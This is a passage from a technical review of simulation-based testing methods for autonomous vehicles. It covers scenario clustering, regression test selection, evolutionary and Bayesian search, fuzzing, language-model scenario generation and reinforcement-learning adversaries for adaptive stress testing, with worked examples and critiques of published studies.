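Similar scenarios can also end up in different groups. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a testing method that removes duplicate failures with a distance threshold, which its developers set using about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions could still count as distinct. That error wastes some runs, whereas grouping different failures together can hide one of them.

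The error from testing one case per group depends on how the tester picks that case. Suppose a group contains 100 cut-ins and the software fails in 5 of them. A case drawn at random will pass 95% of the time, and the tester will then count the whole group as safe. Averaged over many such groups, random draws still give the right overall failure rate if the tester weights each result by the size of its group, as in ordinary stratified sampling. Always picking the central case, or the most extreme one, can bias that estimate.

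### AutoTestReduction

In *Automating Vehicle Validation with AutoTestReduction*, Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, describes its tool for deriving logical scenarios from vehicle recordings. An autoencoder identifies which features matter, including which influences from other vehicles are relevant. The tool then clusters the recordings by these features, and the clusters become the logical scenarios. The institute's *Runtime Scenario Identification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) states that the learned description of each scenario covers the characteristics that must, may or must not occur in it. For a cut-in, this might mean that another vehicle must enter the lane, rain may fall, and a third vehicle must not be between the two.

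The approach goes back at least to *Observation based creation of minimal test suites for autonomous vehicles* (2017). In *Mining Test Inputs for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Wolschke, Rombach and colleagues looked for cause-and-effect relationships in lane changes by trucks on highways and assembled them into test cases. One such relationship might be that a slow vehicle ahead leads a truck to change lanes.

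A logical scenario still contains many concrete ones, so the clustering alone does not determine how many tests are run. A larger package, FastLoop+AutoTestReduction, developed with the engineering company RevoAI, runs the scenarios with different parameter values. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI Automated Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists "reinforcement based test optimization" among the package's features, but the institute gives no test counts for either stage.

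The tool also uses these clusters to detect new situations once the vehicle is on the road. It treats a recording that fits none of them as a new relevant case, which engineers can add to the tests. This also reduces how much data a fleet has to store and send. But an unusual recording isn't necessarily dangerous, and a dangerous one may go unnoticed if the autoencoder discarded the detail that made it dangerous.

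### Regression tests for a new version

In regression testing, developers rerun existing tests after each change to the driving software to check that the change hasn't broken something that worked before. The results from earlier versions give them more information than the scenarios alone. A selection tool learns from the tests and those results which features are associated with failure, and returns a subset of the tests. A prioritisation tool returns all the tests, reordered so that the failures come early.

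In *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) compared five selection tools on 32,580 simulator tests, divided into 36 suites. In each test, a self-driving car follows a different road. The organisers already had all the test results. For each suite, they gave the tools 80% of the tests to learn from, about 724 on average, and had them choose from the other 181 or so.

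Birchler and colleagues report how many tests each tool kept and what share of those failed, but not what share of all failures it kept. We can estimate that share from the published averages. About 38% of randomly selected tests failed, so 181 tests would contain about 69 failures. The best tool, ITS4SDC, kept 68 tests, of which 80% failed. It therefore kept about 55 failures, or 80% of the total.

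| Tool | Tests kept, of about 181 | Kept tests that failed | Estimated share of all failures retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 80% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 56% |
| Random selection | 88 | 38% | 49% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 46% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 36% |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 15% |

The share of kept tests that fail is a poor measure on its own. DRVN ranked second on it but discarded about 85% of the failing tests. ITS4SDC did well both on this measure and at keeping failing tests. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes the neural network it uses, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. This type of network processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, which suits a road made of successive bends.

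However, the competition didn't test selection for a new software version. Within each suite, the tools learned from and chose between tests that used the same driving software settings. The results therefore show how well a tool predicts failures on new roads when the software stays the same, but a developer with an update needs to predict where the new version will fail on roads already tested.

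Selecting likely failures can also miss regressions, which are tests that used to pass and now fail, because a tool that has learned from the old version will tend to discard tests that used to pass. A developer could guard against this by also running a random sample of the discarded tests. If all 30 tests in a sample passed, the failure-free formula would give an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate among the discarded tests, with 95% confidence.

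Prioritisation discards nothing, though a developer who stops early still leaves tests unrun. Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026), in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, drew new suites of 10 to 200 tests from the same collection and scored each order by the average percentage of faults detected:

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (nm) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m the number that fail, and TFᵢ the position of the i-th failing test. If only the first and third of ten tests fail, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

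RoadFury, the best tool, averaged 0.80. The highest possible score is 1 − m/(2n), or about 0.81 if 38% of the tests failed, as in the 2025 competition. By that estimate, RoadFury's order was close to perfect. On average, it reached the first failure after 52 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 146 for a random order, and the last after 3,273 seconds, compared with 5,781. This is a 43% reduction in the time to find every failure, but a developer who doesn't already know the results can't tell which failure is the last.

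Two tools with similar scores often failed to produce a valid order. EagleSemble succeeded on 521 of 3,600 suites. ITEP4SDC is designed to predict test failures from a road's curvature, angles and length (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026, *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*). In a companion contest, it succeeded on 5,941 of 41,600 suites (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). The published scores leave out the suites on which a tool failed, so the averages for these two tools are a poor guide to how they would perform in regular use.

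Other methods remove near-duplicates and order the cases that remain. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) presents a method that converts each frame of a driving recording into a list of features, divides the recording into segments and reduces their number. It then orders the remaining segments by how much of the variety in driving scenes they cover. A method from the software engineering conference SANER (2026) clusters similar roads, keeps representatives, and prioritizes roads with complex geometry, difficult driving or past failures.

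Developers sometimes need more tests after a software update. If the old version failed in a cut-in at a gap of 20 metres and the new version passes, the fault may be gone, or it may now appear at 22 metres. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool that takes one known failure and generates controlled variations with the same root cause. Engineers run all the variations after an update to see whether the fault has disappeared, weakened or persisted. A selection tool that treated these variations as duplicates would remove the tests engineers need to check whether the fault has been repaired or now occurs under slightly different conditions.

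## Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation

Instead of fixing the tests in advance, a tester can use each result to decide what to run next. If a cut-in at 20 metres ends with half a metre to spare, the next run might try 18 metres. This requires a fitness function, because a pass or a fail alone gives no direction to follow. The natural comparison is with random search, which draws the same number of cases uniformly from the parameter ranges. (Uniform draws don't match how often cases occur in traffic, so random search doesn't measure a failure rate on the road either.)

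### One generation of NSGA-II

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of scenarios, combines the better ones into new scenarios, and repeats this for many generations. NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, can optimise several fitness functions at once, and researchers often use it to test driving software.

*OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023) uses evolutionary search to test an emergency braking system. A car drives along a straight road, and a hidden pedestrian steps out ahead of it. The search varies the car's speed (1 to 22 metres per second), the pedestrian's walking speed (0.5 to 3 metres per second) and the distance between them when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 60 metres). Its two fitness functions are the smallest gap between car and pedestrian during the run, which it tries to minimise, and the car's speed at that moment, which it tries to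 maximise. A run fails if the gap reaches zero while the car is still moving.

The table shows one generation with these parameters and uses a population of only four and invented results. Runs A to D are the current population, and E to H are the new scenarios the algorithm derives from them.

| Run | Car speed (m/s) | Walking speed (m/s) | Starting distance (m) | Smallest gap (m) | Car's speed at that moment (m/s) |
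|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.0 | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1.5 | 35 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 2.5 | 50 | 4 | 12 |
| D | 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 1.5 | 35 | 0 | 9 |
| F | 14 | 2.5 | 46 | 3.5 | 4 |
| G | 5 | 2.0 | 50 | 9 | 5 |
| H | 20 | 2.5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

One run dominates another if it is better on at least one fitness function and no worse on the others. B dominates A because the car came closer to the pedestrian and was going faster when it did, and C also dominates A. Among B, C and D, a smaller gap always comes with a lower speed, so none of them dominates another. These three form the first front, and A goes in the second.

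To select a parent, NSGA-II picks two runs at random and keeps the one from the better front. If both are in the same front, it keeps the one whose fitness values are further from those of its neighbours, which preserves variety. Suppose this gives two pairs of parents, B with C and C with D.

Crossover exchanges parameter values between parents. Swapping the car speeds of B and C gives E and F, and swapping the starting distances of C and D gives H and G. Many implementations blend the two numbers instead of swapping them. Mutation then changes a few values at random. Here it lowers F's starting distance from 50 to 46 metres.

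The simulator runs the four new scenarios, and the algorithm ranks all eight together. E is a collision at 9 metres per second and H is a near miss at 20. No run dominates either of them, so they form the new first front and survive. B, C and D form the next front, but the population has room for only two more. The algorithm keeps C and D because they have the most extreme fitness values of the three. The next generation starts from C, D, E and H.

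An evolutionary search normally takes about as many runs as the population size times the number of generations, though some variants take more. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a framework for testing driver-assistance systems, uses a population of 75 for 50 generations by default and allows up to 7,500 runs, twice the 3,750 this calculation gives.

After the search, OpenSBT fits a decision tree to the results to describe where the critical cases lie. In the pedestrian example, one condition it derived was a car speed below 8.33 metres per second. Such a rule can help with debugging but may not hold in parts of the parameter space where the search ran few cases.

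### Bayesian optimisation

A genetic algorithm with a population of 40 executes 40 runs before it uses any of their results. If each run takes minutes, it can be worth doing more computation between runs to reduce their number. Bayesian optimisation does this with a surrogate model, a fast model that predicts the outcome of a run. It updates this model after every run and uses it to choose the next case.

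The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives each untested case a predicted score and a standard deviation. It starts from a formula for how closely the scores of two cases, x and x′, should be related:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² · exp(−½ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

σ_f sets how much the score varies overall. ℓᵢ is the length scale of parameter i, roughly the distance over which a change in that parameter makes a noticeable difference. The algorithm estimates both from the runs.

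Suppose the gap is the only parameter, its length scale is 10 metres, and the tester has run one test, at 20 metres. At 25 metres, the correlation with the tested case is 0.88, and the standard deviation of the prediction falls to 47% of its value before the test. At 50 metres, the correlation is 0.01, so the test has almost no effect on the prediction.

After n runs with scores y, the prediction and its variance at a new case x are

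μ(x) = k_xᵀ K⁻¹ y
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ K⁻¹ k_x

where K holds the value of k for every pair of tested cases and k_x holds its value between x and each tested case. The prediction is a weighted sum of the scores so far, and the uncertainty is small only near cases that the tester has run.

An acquisition function then picks the next case. A common one is expected improvement:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − y⁺ − ξ) · Φ(z) + σ(x) · φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − y⁺ − ξ) / σ(x)

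Here a higher score means more danger, y⁺ is the highest score so far and ξ is an optional margin. Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. When ξ is zero, the formula gives the expected amount by which a case's score would exceed y⁺, counting any score below y⁺ as zero.

For example, if the score is how far the car strays sideways, the highest score so far might be 2.5 metres. For a case close to the one that produced it, the model predicts 2.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a case in an unexplored region, it predicts 2.0 metres with a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected improvements are 0.11 and 0.20 metres, so the search tests the case in the unexplored region next.

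Other acquisition functions can choose a different case. The probability of improvement, Φ(z), is 84% for the case near the record and 31% for the unexplored one, so a search that uses it would test near the record again. Thompson sampling draws a random function that fits the results so far and runs the case where that function is highest.

The formula for k assumes that the score changes smoothly, which is doubtful for driving software that relies on machine learning. If the score changes abruptly, the surrogate might predict with high confidence that all scenarios between two safe cases are also safe, and the search could then miss a narrow band of failures there.

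Genetic algorithms can also use surrogates to predict the fitness of each new scenario, then simulate only the promising ones. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) lists several such methods for driving systems, including one that uses neural networks as surrogates and another, SAMOTA, that handles many fitness functions at once. The count of executed cases should still include the runs that supply the surrogate's training data.

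### A motion planner with three and six parameters

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner they had developed earlier at the Politecnico di Milano. The planner drives a simulated car on a straight two-lane highway and decides whether to follow or overtake the vehicle ahead. At each step it solves an optimisation problem to choose the steering, acceleration and braking. The simulator CarMaker models how the car responds.

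No collisions occurred in the study, because the planner treats the car's distance from the other vehicle as a hard constraint. The two other possible failures are that the car leaves the road while swerving or that the planner finds no valid solution at the start.

The basic version varies the speeds of both vehicles and the distance between them. The extended version adds the car's position within its lane, wind gusts and road friction. Awasthi and colleagues first ran a full grid for each version to locate the failures. They then ran ten Bayesian searches for each combination of settings and counted how many runs each search took to find at least one failure of each kind. They also tried expected improvement, but report results only for Thompson sampling and probability of improvement.

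With three parameters, the searches found each kind of failure in fewer than 100 runs on average, including 15 initial runs, compared with 1,331 for the grid. That average excludes searches guided by the probability of improvement, because some of them did not find both kinds within the 150-run limit. Five out of ten missed at least one kind when the score was the car's sideways displacement, and two out of ten did when the score was whether the planner had found a solution. Thompson sampling with the displacement score was the most consistent combination.

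With six parameters, the same combination found road departures quickly but was sometimes slow to find planner failures, taking 472 runs in one search. Alternating between the two scores made the searches shorter and more consistent. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the method is up to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the 19,800-run grid.

However, a full grid is a weak baseline for finding one failure of each kind. The grid results also show how common the failures were, so it is possible to work out how random search would have done:

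| | Three parameters | Six parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the grid | 1,331 | 19,800 |
| Runs in which the car left the road | 56 | 6,174 |
| Runs in which the planner found no solution | 52 | 720 |
| Random runs needed to find both, on average | 37 | 28 |

A few dozen random draws from the grid would thus have been enough to find both kinds of failure. With three parameters, a random search of 150 runs would miss one of the two kinds only about once in 250 attempts, whereas the searches guided by the probability of improvement missed one kind in 7 of 20 attempts. The study shows that Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer runs than a grid, but not that it needs fewer than random search.

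It is also limited evidence about how well the method works with more parameters, because failures were no harder to find in the six-parameter grid than in the three-parameter one. Planner failures made up 3.9% of the smaller grid and 3.6% of the larger one, while road departures rose from 4% to 31% because strong wind and slippery roads destabilised the car. Awasthi and colleagues call the method highly scalable, and the six-parameter searches took about as many runs as the three-parameter ones. The saving looks larger because the grid grew fifteenfold.

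Bayesian optimisation generally gets harder as the number of parameters grows, because each run is informative only within about a length scale of the tested case. If each parameter's range is five length scales wide, ten parameters give 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) separate neighbourhoods, as many as there are cases in the cut-in grid. The problem is milder if only a few parameters matter. In the Milan study, for instance, the car's position within its lane had little effect.

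### Genetic search against covering arrays

A comparison by Klück and colleagues at Graz University of Technology and the engineering company AVL includes random search. They tested their two emergency braking prototypes with a genetic algorithm as well as with covering arrays. The fitness function rewards a low time to collision, and crossover swaps whole road users between scenarios. To select parents, the algorithm draws three scenarios at random and keeps the most dangerous one.

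Klück and colleagues pooled six searches, each with a population of 40 run for five generations, which gave about as many runs as the 978 in the pairwise array. They repeated this ten times for each prototype, and the table gives totals across the repetitions.

| Method | Runs per prototype | Crashes, first prototype | Crashes, second prototype | Frontal collisions with the second pedestrian, second prototype |
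|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 9,957 and 9,417 | 19.9% | 42.1% | 0 |
| Random search | 9,780 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Pairwise array | 978 | 3.7% | 7.9% | 1 |
| Three-way array | 21,418 | 8.6% | 8.9% | 286 |

Genetic search produced crashes 5 times as often as random search on the first prototype and 12 times as often on the second. But 98% of its crashes on the first prototype involved the pedestrian who crosses from the right, sometimes hidden by parked cars or outside the radar's field of view. Klück and colleagues suggest that the search concentrates on these easier crashes and so becomes less likely to find collisions with the pedestrian from the left.

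On the second prototype, genetic search found no frontal collisions with that pedestrian in 9,417 runs. At the three-way array's rate, that many runs would have included about 126. Genetic search covered about 30% of three-way combinations, slightly less than the 34% for random search.

The results of the genetic search also varied widely. One set of runs on the second prototype produced 109 crashes and another produced 661, so a developer who ran the search once could misjudge how often it succeeds.

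Klück and colleagues regard search and covering arrays as complementary. They suggest that search might suit development, when engineers want to find a failure quickly, and that covering arrays might suit the final assessment. A search that finds no failures gives no guarantee, but a system that passes every test in a covering array has handled every listed combination of a given size, though only in the one test where that combination appeared.

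### Why a Pareto front leaves failures out

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) offer a geometric explanation for why searches like NSGA-II miss many failures.

NSGA-II searches for the Pareto front, the set of results that no other possible result dominates. With two fitness functions, each result is a point in a plane and the front is a curve. A failure rule typically marks out an area of that plane, such as all results with a gap below 1 metre and a speed above 2 metres per second. The front can pass through this area but can't cover all of it.

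In general, the front for m fitness functions has at most m − 1 dimensions, while the failure region has m. Likewise, with n scenario parameters, the failing scenarios form an n-dimensional region, but the scenarios that produce the front form a set of at most n − 1 dimensions. The argument assumes that no parameter or fitness function is redundant, and it applies whichever algorithm approximates the front.

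In the pedestrian example, this can hide a fault. A collision at 9 metres per second dominates every slower collision. If the slower collisions have a different cause, such as a sensor that misses pedestrians at close range, the algorithm will tend to replace them with faster collisions instead of exploring around them.

However, this argument concerns where the search converges, and a tester can also keep the failures it finds before then. Any finite set of runs is also only a set of points, whether an algorithm or chance picks them. Testers therefore have to measure how much of the failure region a search misses in practice.

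### Valet parking and handwritten digits

Sorokin and colleagues measured it on an industrial valet parking system, which drives a car to a parking space while a hidden pedestrian crosses its path. The parameters were the car's speed (0.3 to 3 metres per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 metres per second) and the moment when the pedestrian sets off (0 to 5 seconds). As in the earlier example, the fitness functions were based on the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed when it came closest. The study used three failure rules, with the stricter ones requiring a closer or faster encounter.

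They ran a grid of 25 values per parameter to locate the failures. Of its 15,625 cases, 558 failed under the loosest rule, 90 under the middle one and 62 under the strictest. They then gave each search method 2,000 runs (50 generations of 40 for NSGA-II) and repeated every search ten times.

They scored the searches by coverage inverted distance:

CID = (1/|Z|) · Σ d_z

Z is the set of failures in the grid, and d_z is the distance in parameter space from failure z to the nearest failure the search found. A lower score means better coverage. In an illustration with two separate failure regions, a search that covers one densely and misses the other scores 0.237. A search that finds a few failures in each region scores 0.163, and one that finds many in both scores 0.084. Sorokin and colleagues counted every failure found during the search, not only those in the final population, so NSGA-II's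 score included failures it later discarded.

| Method | Loosest rule | Middle rule | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |
| NSGA-II with added diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |

Random search had the best average under every rule. Its lead over NSGA-II was statistically significant under the loosest and middle rules but not under the strictest. OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidate scenarios through the parameter space, did no better than random search.

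NSGA-II found more failures than random search. In one search under the loosest rule, it found 429 compared with 89, but the failures it found were close together, while those found by random search were spread across the failure region. Judging the methods by the number of failures would therefore favour NSGA-II, even though it left more of the region unexplored.

To add diversity, Sorokin and colleagues gave NSGA-II an extra fitness function that rewards distance from earlier tests, and replaced the most dominated scenarios in each generation with random ones. These changes closed an average of 52.1% of the gap to random search across both experiments. In valet parking, random search was still significantly better under the loosest rule, but the difference was not significant under the other two.

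The other experiment tested a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The search started from images of a 5 that the network classified correctly and altered the strokes slightly until the network misclassified them. One fitness function compared the network's confidence in the right digit with its confidence in the most likely wrong one, and the other measured the image's brightness. With 1,000 runs per search and 20 starting images, random search covered the failures significantly better than NSGA-II, its diversified version and OMOPSO under all three failure rules. But failures were common, at 18% to 27% of the reference cases, which favours random search.

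These results also don't show that random search would be the better method for mature software, where failures on the road are rarer. Even under the strictest parking rule, about one case in 250 failed, and random search found 10 failures in one search. If one case in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random runs would have only a 2% chance of finding any, and random search can't cover a failure region that it never hits. Coverage inverted distance is also an average over failures. If 5 of the 558 failures formed a separate small region at a distance of 0.8 from the nearest discovery, missing them would raise the score by only 0.007, even if they had the most serious cause.

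Sorokin and colleagues did find that guided search with NSGA-II reached a first failure sooner than random search. In valet parking it took 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations on average under the three rules, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random search. The random-search figure for the loosest rule looks too high if an iteration means 40 runs, since 89 failures in 2,000 runs is about one in every 22. The advantage under the strictest rule is easier to believe. It is also more useful, because testers most need help finding rare failures.

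Other research also supports using guided search to find failures. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes AV-Fuzzer, a genetic method that found a broader range of safety violations in the Apollo driving software than random fuzzing did. Guided search also does well at finding the Pareto front. In one test, *TESTNAV* (2026), a robustness testing method, scored an average of 0.704 for recovering the front, compared with 0.510 for random search.

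The evidence is mixed on whether evolutionary search produces more varied tests. Sorokin and colleagues cite one study in which a genetic algorithm produced more diverse tests than random search, and another in which NSGA-II produced less diverse ones. The testing method *Dynasto* combines reinforcement learning with a search over starting conditions. Varying those conditions revealed about 22% more groups of failures than leaving them out of the search, but choosing them with a genetic algorithm was not significantly better than choosing them at random.

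### Rewarding novelty: the MDPFuzz replication

If guided searches tend to cluster, one remedy is to reward runs that differ from earlier ones. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, does this for software that makes a series of decisions, including driving software. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates random starting situations and then makes small changes to them. It keeps a changed situation for further use if the software earns a lower reward than before, which suggests that it is getting into difficulty. MDPFuzz also keeps a situation if the run was unusual, which it measures as

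d = p(s₀) · Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states in the run and p is a probability density that the program estimates from earlier runs. A low value of d means that the sequence of states is unlike what came before.

Pang and colleagues reported finding more failures with this coverage guidance. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, for example, the program stored the final state of each run instead of its starting state, so later tests began where an earlier run had ended. After they fixed the bugs, coverage guidance helped only in the driving task, which uses the CARLA simulator.

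They then reimplemented the method from its published description and compared it with random testing and with a simpler fuzzer that ignores coverage. Each method had 5,000 tests in seven tasks, including driving, aircraft collision avoidance and landing a spacecraft. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the landing task, where only about 0.5% of cases fail, all three methods performed equally.

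The simpler fuzzer, without coverage guidance, found at least as many failures in every task, including 33% more in driving and 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance. Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage model and found none that justified using it. Computing coverage also more than doubled the total running time in most tasks. The exception was driving, because the simulation itself is slow.

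The fuzzers' success against random testing is consistent with the valet parking results, because Mazouni and colleagues counted failures and didn't measure how much of the failure region the tests reached. In their plot of failures from the driving task, those from random testing were widely scattered, while those from the fuzzers were concentrated in clusters that random testing had covered less. The plot compresses 406 dimensions into two, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that in driving, too, a fuzzer can find more failures without finding a wider variety.

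### Search guided by language models

A language model can take over proposing new scenarios. It receives a description of the situation and the results of earlier runs, writes a new scenario, and revises it based on the simulation results. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) does this in a closed loop between a "student" and a "teacher" model, aiming to produce collisions. LeGEND, an earlier method, uses a language model to turn a general description of a scenario into a detailed one.

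A language model can change the structure of a scenario as well as its numbers. NSGA-II can adjust the pedestrian's speed over thousands of runs, but it cannot add a parked van that blocks the driver's view unless an engineer has included the van as a parameter. A language model might suggest the van straight away, because accident descriptions often mention such obstructions.

It is hard to tell how many runs this saves. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies of scenario generation and found no standard measures for evaluating the results. They also warn that a generated scenario can read coherently and still contain movements no real vehicle could make. A crash in such a scenario isn't evidence of a fault in the driving software. A fair comparison would therefore give random search the same number of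 runs as the language model, and would count runs of impossible scenarios towards the language model's total.

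## Reinforcement learning that looks for failures

Reinforcement learning can train a program, called the adversary, to drive the other car. The adversary receives a reward when the driving software fails. Unlike most of the searches described so far, it can react to the automated car during the run. Training produces a policy for provoking failures instead of a list of cases.

### How an adversary learns

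*Dynasto* uses a small adversary of this kind. Its state is eight numbers: the position and velocity of each of two cars in two directions. Its actions are lane changes and speed adjustments. An episode lasts at most 40 steps and ends early if the cars collide. The adversary earns its reward only for collisions that meet the rules for a valid failure.

The simplest way to train such an adversary is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the return the learner expects after taking action a in state s. After each step, the learner corrects one entry:

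Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a crash earns 1 and everything else earns 0, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a table that starts at zero. The adversary cuts in and brakes, and the automated car hits it. The entry for braking rises to 0.1. The entry for cutting in stays at zero because the learner updated it one step earlier, before the crash. If a later episode passes through the same states, that entry rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The effect of a crash on the table therefore spreads back one step per visit, and only if the learner returns to the same states.

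The learner explores by taking a random action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Testers usually start ε at 1 and lower it during training.

With continuous positions and speeds, exactly the same state almost never recurs. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the value of every action. An experience at a gap of 20 metres also changes the estimates at 20.1 metres. The training program stores past steps and trains the network on random batches of them. It computes the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) with an older copy of the network, so that the target doesn't change with every update to the network. The method still has to compare all actions, so it needs a finite list of them.

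Policy-gradient methods need no such list. Their network outputs the policy itself, for example the mean and spread of a distribution from which the program draws an acceleration. Training changes the network's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(a | s) · A(s, a)]

where the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Two common variants, trust region policy optimisation and proximal policy optimisation, limit how far the policy can move in one update. These methods mostly need fresh runs after each update, whereas a deep Q-network can reuse stored steps many times. The difference matters when a run takes minutes.

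### Adaptive stress testing

Rewarding an adversary only for crashes does not train it to behave like a real road user. Adaptive stress testing addresses this by searching for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) defines the task this way and applies it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

The probability of a sequence of disturbances is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning because it maximises a sum of rewards. If the reward for each step is log p(a | s), and a run without a failure receives a very large penalty, the best policy reaches a failure by the most likely route.

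Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At each step, the adversary sets six numbers for every pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. It can therefore cause a crash through the pedestrian's movement, through faulty sensing, or both. The reward is

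- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian,
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out,
- −log(1 + M) at every other step.

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an action lies from the average pedestrian's behaviour, in units of the usual variation. The distance in the second line guides the learner before it has seen any crash.

The driving software brakes for the nearest pedestrian in the road and ignores people who have not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew about this weakness, and the adversary exploited it. They compared a policy-gradient method with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences as branches of a tree. Both found collisions in all three versions of the scenario, but the policy-gradient method found more likely ones in fewer simulation steps. Much of the difference in likelihood came from the small sensor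 errors that the tree search kept adding over a long run.

Which failure is "most likely" depends on the model of pedestrians, which here assumes that they hold their course on average, whatever the car does. The reward is also only a proxy for probability. One action at M = 4 incurs a penalty of 1.61, while two actions at M = 2 incur a total of 2.20, so the reward favours the single violent action. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, the two milder actions together are about 55 times as likely as the violent one. The search can therefore return a failure that isn't the most likely one even under that distribution.

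Training takes even more computation if the learner has to start again for each starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) identify this weakness in the earlier method, which also ignored what similar starting positions have in common. They propose a solver that avoids the restarts. Lee describes a variant for regression testing that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another.

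Like other forms of falsification, adaptive stress testing doesn't give the failure rate. Estimating that takes other methods, such as dense reinforcement learning.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to return crashes such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and to return the same kind repeatedly. This happens because the reward counts such crashes as collisions. The adversary controls the pedestrian but not the car, so the most direct way to a collision is often to have the pedestrian cause it.

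Their remedy was to count a collision only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. They took the definition of improper behaviour from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would occur if everyone obeyed them. For one car following another, the minimum safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the response time, a is the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking required of the follower, and B is the hardest braking possible for the leader. A car behaves improperly if it fails to respond as the rules require once the situation has become dangerous.

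The result depends on the parameters. For the cut-in at 60 and 40 km/h with a gap of 20 metres, setting b and B to 0.7 times gravitational acceleration and a to 0.1 times gives a safe gap of about 11 metres if the response time is zero, so the cut-in is harmless. Corso and colleagues chose zero because their simulated driver has no delay. A response time of half a second increases the safe gap to 20.9 metres, which makes the same cut-in dangerous.

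They trained one policy with the ordinary reward and one with the new reward, and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors led the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it, which is a failure engineers can act on.

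In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, the ordinary reward mostly produced failures in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. To reduce this repetition, Corso and colleagues also tried a reward that grows with the average distance between a new failure's trajectory and those of earlier failures.

### Comparing the software with a careful driver

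Replaying the crash with a different driver tests avoidability more directly. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) attribute a collision to the driving software if a careful, competent driver in its place would have avoided it. Their main reference driver is the model in Regulation No. 157 that anticipates risk and brakes in proportion to it.

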